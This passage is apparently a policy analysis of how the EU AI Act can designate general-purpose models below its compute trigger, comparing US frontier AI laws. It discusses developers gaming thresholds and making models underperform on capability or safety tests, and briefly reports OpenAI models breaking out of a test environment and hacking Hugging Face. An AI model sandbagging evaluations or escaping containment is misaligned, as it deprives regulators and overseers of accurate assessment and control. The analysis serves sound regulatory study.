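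The Act also has a lighter tier for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers in this tier must keep technical documentation that the Commission can request. This documentation gives the Commission a better starting point for finding risky models than US regulators have for finding risky small livestock farms, which don't report to the permit program.

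### What the stricter tier requires

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models have systemic risk.

The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the additional duties in the stricter tier. The provider must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse.

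These duties last for the model's whole life. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same original large training run as one model, so a provider can't leave the tier by renaming an update. But a designation covers only that model, whereas MetLife's covered the whole company. If the provider trains another model from scratch and again uses less than 10^25 operations, the Commission needs a new decision to designate it.

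### The seven criteria

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the annex in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Their number |
| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens |
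| (c) Training compute | Operations, or estimates based on cost, time or energy use |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Their type, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each |
| (e) Capabilities | Test results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| (f) Reach among businesses | Presumed high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
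| (g) Reach among end users | Number of registered end users |

The first three criteria measure what went into the model, much as the trigger does. A model below the 10^25 trigger will often have modest figures for these too, so the case for designating it would probably depend on the other four. The Commission notes in its published answers that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

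Criterion (d) mentions biological sequences, but the power covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines give a weather model as an example of a model too narrow to count. For the same reason, the Commission probably could not designate a model that could only design proteins, however dangerous it was.

The Act sets no weights or minimum scores for the criteria. Recital 111, in the explanatory text at the start of the Act, calls for an "overall assessment" of them.

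The Digital Markets Act uses the same figure of 10,000 business users in its test for gatekeepers. In the AI Act, a model that reaches this figure is presumed only to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission still has to consider the other criteria.

It's unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, and Recital 111 treats reach as a separate source of systemic risk. But the Act's definition of systemic risk ties it to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines use that definition to explain how a provider can show that a model has no systemic risk. The provider of a widely used model without high-impact capabilities could therefore argue that the Commission has no power to designate it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger,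 Hovy and colleagues, 2025) studies this criterion for the Commission's research service.

Both user counts also depend on registration. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may never register with the provider. A freely downloadable model could therefore have a huge reach but hardly any registered users.

The Commission can specify or update the criteria in further legislation, but it doesn't seem likely to do so soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document had "de-prioritized" the designation criteria for the year. Providers therefore have less guidance than FSOC had published before it designated MetLife. But a court also can't overturn a designation for departing from detailed guidance if the Commission hasn't issued any.

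### From an alert to a decision

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on how to apply the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter tier. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of its members must agree, which means at least 31 experts when all 60 seats are filled.

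After an alert, the Commission can inform a board of member state representatives and then demand information from the provider and test the model. But it doesn't have to investigate or designate the model. An alert is therefore weaker than a petition under the US stormwater rules, which regulators must answer. Still, an alert from 31 experts would be hard to ignore, particularly if it became public.

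Article 52 sets no deadlines and doesn't describe a hearing before designation, but the Commission's guidelines describe one for a closely related decision, the rejection of a provider's argument that its model is harmless. The provider receives a draft of the decision and can respond before it becomes final. It can also see its file, except for confidential material, and the final decision must give reasons. The Commission bases these rights on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects people and companies against any unfair individual decision, so the same rights should apply to designation.

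*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a more detailed procedure for model evaluations and fines, but not for designations. For example, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a designation, and normally has two months to do so. The courts generally allow the Commission some room for judgment on complex technical questions, much as Judge Collyer had to allow FSOC. A lawsuit does not suspend the provider's duties unless the court orders a suspension.

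The provider has no grace period. A company could be breaking the law on the day it learns of its designation because it hasn't yet evaluated its model. The draft decision would give it some warning, and the Commission could choose not to fine it immediately, but Article 52 does not guarantee either.

### Leaving the tier

Starting six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model but keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. US law is more generous to companies, since FSOC must review every designation at least once a year, even without a request.

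New reasons may not be hard to find, however, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. The provider of a model designated in January could point in July to much better models that competitors had since released. This argument would be weaker if the Commission had based the designation mainly on the model's reach, which might have grown in the meantime.

A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can instead rebut the presumption of systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the trigger or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so many of these notifications should arrive before training is complete. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, for example because test results show it is far behind the leading models.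 The provider bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The model stays in the tier while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII after accepting a provider's rebuttal. Suppose a model narrowly crosses the trigger but performs poorly, and the Commission accepts the rebuttal. If the provider later adds tools that let the model work for days without supervision, the Commission can bring it back into the tier. The provider must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially. Providers therefore gain less from lobbying for an exemption, because it may not be permanent.

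### When the duties begin

The Commission's guidelines give different starting dates for a model that it designates under Annex XIII and one whose provider failed to notify it.

| Situation | When the duties begin | Fine for failing to notify? |
|---|---|---|
| Model above the trigger, provider notifies the Commission | When the model meets the condition | No |
| Model above the trigger, provider does not notify | When the model meets the condition | Possible |
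| Model below the trigger, Commission designates it under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | No |

Suppose two companies release models on January 1, 2027, and the Commission designates both a year later. The first company used 9 × 10^24 operations to train its model, so it had none of the stricter duties in 2027. The second used 2 × 10^25 and didn't tell the Commission, so it was in breach for the whole year.

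Fines can far exceed the cost of complying. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, and the tier's duties would cost it €30 million over a model's life (both figures are invented). If it hides a model above the trigger and the Commission finds out, it could owe €600 million in fines on top of the €30 million. On average, hiding the model then saves money only if the chance of getting caught is below about 5%.

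If the company instead stays below the trigger and the Commission designates its model halfway through the model's life, the duties cost €15 million and there is no fine. The company saves €15 million even if it knows the Commission will designate the model, although it may lose some revenue from selling a less capable one.

Delay matters more for AI models than for most products because developers replace them quickly. The Commission took eight months to designate iPadOS. In the toy model, a designation that was certain to come after eight months left a range of only 2.6 units when the burden was spread over ten years. If an AI model is on sale for only 18 months, the same delay lets the company avoid 44% of the burden, and the range rises to 6.7 units.

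### Changing the trigger for everyone

The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, including more efficient algorithms and hardware.

If the Commission were worried about a single model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, it could lower the trigger to 8 × 10^24. But this would also cover every other model above the new figure, however harmless, and the company could train its next model with 7.9 × 10^24 to stay below it. Designating only the one model would avoid both problems. If dozens of models below the trigger had become dangerous because training had grown more efficient, however, changing the trigger would be faster and fairer than making dozens of decisions.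 Providers would also know in advance whether their models were covered.

The Commission may be more likely to raise the trigger than to lower it. In a separate set of answers, it says an update would be meant to continue to "single out the most advanced models". If it raised the trigger to 10^26, models between the old and new triggers would no longer fall into the stricter tier automatically, and the Commission would have to designate any that still seemed dangerous. The Federal Reserve's plan to raise some of its thresholds for banks would have a similar effect.

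A delegated act could also add a test based on a model's capabilities. A provider would then have to notify the Commission of any model that met the test, whatever its training compute. The duties would begin when the model met the test rather than when the Commission learned of it, so companies would lose most of the advantage they now get from delay. The Commission has had this power from the start and apparently hasn't used it.

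### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can now demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, impose fines, and make providers restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It plans to rely first on informal technical discussions and to use these powers when discussions are not enough.

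The detailed rules on evaluations and fines took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission request the same access to a model that the provider's employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach. On August 24, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

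Much of the Commission's attention has gone to the leading AI companies, whose most advanced models are almost certainly above the trigger already. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). In September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents pointed out that the Commission can recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

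The AI Office has few people to spare for models below the trigger. It has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, if the 2027 budget allows. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

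Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers developing the most capable models. The advice is sensible because these models probably pose the greatest risks, but following it would leave the office even less time to look for dangerous models below 10^25.

Testing models is also difficult. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now compel access, but testing still takes time and expertise. The provider of a model below the trigger may not have done the safety evaluations that the stricter tier requires, so the Commission itself might have to produce much of the evidence for a designation.

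The scientific panel could help with this. It first met shortly before enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about AI models escaping human control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). The panel met again on November 23 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission has not announced any qualified alert.

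Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, though it can leave out trade secrets. No list appears to be public yet, so outsiders can't easily tell which models are in the tier or whether the Commission has accepted any rebuttals. An unannounced designation is possible but seems unlikely while the criteria are a low priority and the staff are busy with the largest models. A developer deciding how much compute to use for its next model therefore has no past decisions to help it estimate its chance of designation.

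## Whether designation could reach an AI model kept below the compute trigger

Training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is 63% of the EU's trigger, and the developer could add almost nine trillion tokens before crossing it. A model like this can outperform one trained with several times as much computation. The Commission could designate it, but would first need evidence of what the model can do or how widely people use it.

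### Four routes below the trigger

In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. These exceptions largely determine how capable a model can become while staying below the trigger of 10^25 floating-point operations.

| Route | What the provider must count | What the provider can leave out |
|---|---|---|
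| Better training methods | Training the final model | Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data |
| Learning from a larger model's outputs | Generating private training data, including data it discards | Training the larger model, and generating data that is publicly accessible |
| More computation at the time of use | Training the model to use it well | Running the model after release, and training separate models that grade its answers |
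| Further training by another company | Both companies' training, if the addition exceeds a third of the original | An addition of up to a third |

Finding better methods can take a lot of compute. A company could use 5 × 10^24 operations on experiments and 6.3 × 10^24 on the final model, and report only 6.3 × 10^24, as long as the experiments contributed nothing to the model except what staff learned from them.

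Distillation means training a model on a larger model's outputs. Suppose a company already has a 400-billion-parameter model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. It trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens of ordinary text and one trillion tokens generated by the larger model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the generated data adds 8 × 10^23 operations, and the smaller model's total is still about 6.3 × 10^24.

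If the company keeps only the best tenth of what the larger model writes, it has to generate ten trillion tokens, which raises the total compute to about 1.35 × 10^25, above the trigger. But if it publishes the data it keeps, the guidelines seem to let it exclude the compute used for generation, which lowers the total to about 5.5 × 10^24. Few companies would publish the data just to avoid the stricter tier, because that would also give it to competitors.

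A company can't rely on distillation to keep every small model below the trigger. If it compresses a large model instead of training a new one, the European Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets them as keeping smaller variants in the general-purpose category if the larger model qualified. It's less clear how far this applies to a small model trained from scratch only on a larger one's outputs. A company also can't stay below the trigger by training two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and merging them, because it must add up the computation behind both.

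Extra computation used after release is harder for any training threshold to capture. Many models give better answers when they write out long chains of reasoning or try a problem several times. This takes computation whenever someone uses the model, but none of that computation is part of training.

Further training by another company can apparently take a model past the compute trigger without either company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the trigger, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute. A company that modifies a model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if it adds more than a third, and the original developer is responsible only for changes that it makes or commissions. The one-third figure is only indicative, however,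 so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider of the modified model.

The guidelines also allow providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.1 × 10^25. But a company can't lower its count by switching to less precise arithmetic, because every operation counts equally.

### Efficiency or avoidance

Better methods and distillation save money, so developers would use them even without the AI Act. Threshold gaming would mean doing something that makes sense only because of the trigger, such as stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations or publishing data that the company would rather keep secret.

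There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has deliberately kept a model below the compute trigger. This would also be hard to detect, because few companies disclose how much compute they use and the 30% margin would blur any bunching just below the trigger. Many developers are evidently willing to cross the trigger. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months.

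A developer close to the trigger could avoid it while giving up little capability. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would lose less than a twentieth as much capability as a tenfold cut. In the toy model, k is low for small cuts.

The Commission would struggle to designate a model kept just below the compute trigger. It has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models, and a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations using ordinary methods would probably be well behind them. US regulators have the same difficulty designating a well-run hog farm with just under 2,500 pigs. The power is better suited to unusually efficient models, whose developers may never have thought about the trigger.

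### Evidence about a model that nobody had to report

If the Commission suspects that a developer has understated its compute, it can compare different estimates. The guidelines let providers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. With Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, and reaching the trigger would take about 5.6 million. If a cloud company's records showed seven million chip-hours for the training run, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy.

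*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of comparison, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. These checks can expose a false report, but if a model really used 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the Commission needs evidence about its capability or reach to designate it.

For a closed model, the Commission can start with the provider's technical documentation, but to test the model it would have to ask for access or use its power to demand it. Providers of free, open-source models below the trigger don't have to keep this documentation, but the Commission can download their models and test them itself.

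Testing a model on its own may not reveal all the risks it poses. The European Commission says in its published answers that models below the trigger may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A model that looks harmless in a question-and-answer test could be much more capable with good scaffolding, which another company may have built.

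The Commission has not adopted a test of capability or reach. In October 2025, its science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts that propose ways to measure both, but the studies don't represent the Commission's position.

### Is the model general-purpose?

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a provider could try to avoid designation by arguing that its model is too narrow. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring what a model can do to decide whether it is general-purpose. The framework does not assess whether the model poses systemic risk.

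The framework reduces 14 cognitive abilities to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators label each test question by how much it demands of these abilities, so the results show how difficult a task the model can handle, not just how many questions it got right. They then compare the model with human performance and combine the four domain results into one measure of generality.

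The choice of average affects how easily a developer could keep a model from being classed as general-purpose. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model reaches level 4 in three domains and level 1 in a fourth, and the pass mark is 3. The model counts as general-purpose under the ordinary average, which is 3.25, but not under the harmonic mean, which penalises a weak domain more heavily and is only 2.3. A developer could therefore avoid the classification under the harmonic mean by making the model bad at one kind of task. Burden and colleagues consider both averages but don't recommend either or set a pass mark.

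### A capability score

*A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses whether a model is among the most capable, the question that matters more for designation. It combines the model's results on several benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It weights the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination that best captures the differences between models.

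The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), which used published benchmark results to compare models from many developers. To illustrate it, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, GPQA-diamond has questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

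A model would have high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as well as a reference model chosen by the regulator. The example used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which scored 0.99. The next table lists some of the scores alongside rough compute figures, based on what the developers have published.

| Model | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 |
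| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | Not published | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | −0.02 |

Of the two Llama models, both from Meta, the one with more compute scored higher, as is usual, but this pattern doesn't hold between developers. DeepSeek-V3 scored much higher than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the regulator had adopted this test with GPT-4o as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B would have been candidates for designation, while Meta could have argued that its larger model should leave the tier.

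Hobbhahn and colleagues stress that these results are only a demonstration. The models are also old, and a regulator today would need a much stronger reference. The ranking was fairly stable when the researchers left out one benchmark at a time, but a flawed test run could still badly mislead a regulator. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, came third from last because it kept using up its token allowance before answering.

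### Deliberate underperformance

A developer could deliberately produce a result like DeepSeek-R1's by running its model with poor settings or training it to fail particular tests. This is easier if the regulator uses a cheap screen before calculating the full score. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and then any that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5, though these percentages are illustrative.

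DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.1% on GPQA-diamond. If its developer had lowered this to 39.9% without affecting the other results, the full score would have fallen from 1.83 to 1.33, still well above the reference. But the regulator would not have calculated the full score, because the model would have failed the screen. Letting one test exclude a model therefore weakens the protection that averaging several tests gives against deliberate underperformance.

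Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards. The regulator would prescribe exactly how to run each test and forbid developers to train models on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result. Statistical analysis and whistleblowers could reveal violations. If the regulator repeated a test with the method the provider claimed to have used and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count.

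They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers may avoid a model with poor results. This seems right for companies that advertise their benchmark scores, because the Commission could compare those scores with the official results. It is less convincing for a company that sells a specialised product and can show its quality in other ways. Agent tests, in which a model uses tools to complete longer tasks, are also easier to manipulate than question-and-answer tests because more depends on the scaffolding.

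Hidden test questions would make gaming harder, but providers could no longer tell in advance whether their models qualified. The regulator would also need to replace tests regularly, and the study recommends a review every six months. The study had proposed SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, for the full test. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of its problems in training, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

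### Adding safety tests

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable overall. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes combining capability scores with tests for specific harms. The tests cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

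The proposal has two tiers of testing. All general-purpose models would undergo inexpensive capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold, or that a company intends to use in a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more thorough safety tests. Vanschoren also recommends that human experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, because fixed tests can miss it.

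This order saves money but weakens the case for adding safety tests. A model might have mediocre general abilities but know a lot about dangerous viruses. If it raised no concerns about manipulation or loss of control, it would not normally reach the biological weapons tests. A developer could also avoid those tests by deliberately making its model underperform on the capability tests.

A developer's reputation suffers if it underperforms on capability tests but benefits if it games a safety test. It could train the model to refuse the exact requests in the test but still answer slightly different ones. MLCommons, an industry group, mixes public and private questions in its AILuminate safety benchmark to prevent this.

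Vanschoren describes tests for cyberattacks as fairly mature and tests for manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. For now, a regulator could support a designation with a safety benchmark result showing that a model gives dangerous help. A good result would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe, especially if users can download it and remove its safeguards.

### Counting users

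The study of reach by Röttger and colleagues covers models that are risky because so many people use them. A political bias that barely affects one user could influence public debate if millions of people use the model. The researchers argue that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that harms like this one are almost certainly happening already.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who asks a chatbot a question counts, but someone who reads an article written by the chatbot doesn't. Each month, companies that offer access to models would report how many people in the EU had sent each model more than a set number of requests. The Commission would add up the figures for each model.

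The proposal has two user thresholds, neither with an exact figure. A company would start reporting once it had thousands of users across all its models, which the researchers expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only if the model had millions of users. Reporting could begin several months before the Commission set the exact figures, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed.

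Undercounting is most likely when other companies build a model into their own products. An app with two million users may appear as a single customer in the model developer's records. Röttger and colleagues would make the app's owner report too, but only if the app is above the reporting threshold. If that threshold were 5,000 users, 600 apps with 4,000 users each could leave 2.4 million users out of the total. A large app could also try to avoid reporting by dividing its users among subsidiaries, so the rules would have to treat companies under common ownership as one, as the US livestock rules do for adjoining farms.

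A developer could also release several versions of a model and report each separately. The Commission's guidelines should prevent this, because they count such versions as one model.

Companies' own reports are hard to replace with other data. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and online mentions because these don't show how many people use a model and can be easy to manipulate, and they reject surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. But their study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require reports from companies every month. Without regular reports, the Commission would probably have to request figures about one model at a time, after it suspected that the model had a large reach.

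### The case for keeping compute as the first filter

Erben and colleagues argue that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They point to models that use more computation when answering, learn from data generated by other models, or learn from their own attempts ("self-play"). Frequent updates also make it harder to decide where one model ends and another begins. CERRE (2025), a research organisation, criticises the Act's compute thresholds for relying on a single dimension and moving away from technological neutrality.

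Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best available way to predict a model's capabilities before release. A company can estimate compute before training begins, whereas it can't test capabilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure against hardware records. Compute also costs money, so the burden of a compute threshold falls mostly on companies that can afford it.

A low compute figure is also harder to fake than a low score on a capability test. A developer that underreports its compute may be contradicted by a cloud company's records, and one that wants to actually use less has to train less or find a more efficient method. To get a low test score, a developer may only need to choose settings that make the model perform badly.

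A simpler way of counting would lose some of this advantage. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends counting only the large initial training run, partly because repeatedly measuring compute as a model changes would be impractical. In the distillation example, this would reduce the count from 1.35 × 10^25 to about 5.5 × 10^24, because the company could leave out the computation used to generate data. The EU's broader definition is harder to apply but partly prevents this omission.

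Erben and colleagues recommend using the trigger to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. If tens of models now exceed 10^25, the trigger covers too many for that purpose. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the trigger among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the trigger would solve this problem, but regulators could then reach more models only by designating them.

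The Commission could use a lower compute figure to decide which models below the trigger to test. For example, it could run a standard set of capability tests on every new general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP. Crossing this line would lead only to a test, so developers would have less reason to avoid it than the trigger, as with FSOC's 2012 screen for nonbanks. This line would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

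## US frontier AI laws and bills: fixed numbers and powers to change them

US laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, set a compute trigger ten times as high as the EU's and give regulators much less power to cover models below the trigger. California and New York both set theirs at 10^26 operations by statute. In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act used the same figure and would have let a regulator raise it but never lower it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's trigger but below the one in all three US measures.

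### From the 2023 executive order to the state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more computation than that and share the results of their safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a separate trigger of 10^23. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the conditions for reporting and update them as needed, so the Secretary could have raised or lowered either number without Congress. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule.

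California came close to giving an agency similar freedom with SB 1047, which would have let a state agency reset the compute trigger by regulation from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. His objection is a good argument for a designation power, but legislators didn't draw that conclusion. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047.

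SB 53, the law that California passed instead, has applied since January 2026. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish information about it and report serious safety incidents. It has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that revenue matters in the state laws only for the heavier tier.

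From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both favour a number over a regulator's judgment. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change either figure. No California official can designate an individual developer, and New York's law doesn't seem to allow it either. In the toy model, p is zero for a developer just below the trigger.

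### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a much longer discussion draft from June, which would have exempted any developer with no more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped that exemption and set up three tiers. (It prints the compute trigger as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but clearly means 10^26.)

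| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register |
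| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with reports at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes the revenue figure harder to manipulate. Under SB 53, a developer about to pass $500 million could stay out of the stricter tier for another year by moving a large payment from December to January. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same change would delay entry by a month.

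But a developer that misses any one of the conditions for a tier stays out of it. A laboratory that spends $12 billion on research and sells nothing would never become a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would have to publish reports on its models only if it deployed them. This is odd, because the bill treats the internal use of models as a source of catastrophic risk.

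The compute count covers the original training run and later changes to the model, but doesn't explicitly include the computation used to generate training data. A developer could apparently use 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to have a larger model write the data, and remain below the trigger. Under the EU's guidelines, the developer would normally have to add the two together.

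A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these thresholds by regulation, after public comment. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others. The bill lists more efficient algorithms among the factors to consider. Greater efficiency makes smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute trigger, but only Congress could do that.

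The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Its definition of a developer for this purpose had no minimum size. A company with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have had no federal duties, and California couldn't have lowered its own trigger to cover it. Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, reads this clause as overriding only new state laws. The June draft could also have displaced three existing ones, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

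### Emergency orders

The July bill contains no power to place a developer below the triggers in a stricter tier. It would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend or restrict a particular frontier model, which is a harsher measure than designation. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as the model helping someone release a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

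The procedure would be far quicker than the Financial Stability Oversight Council's:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
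3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which applies the same "arbitrary and capricious" test as in the MetLife case. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

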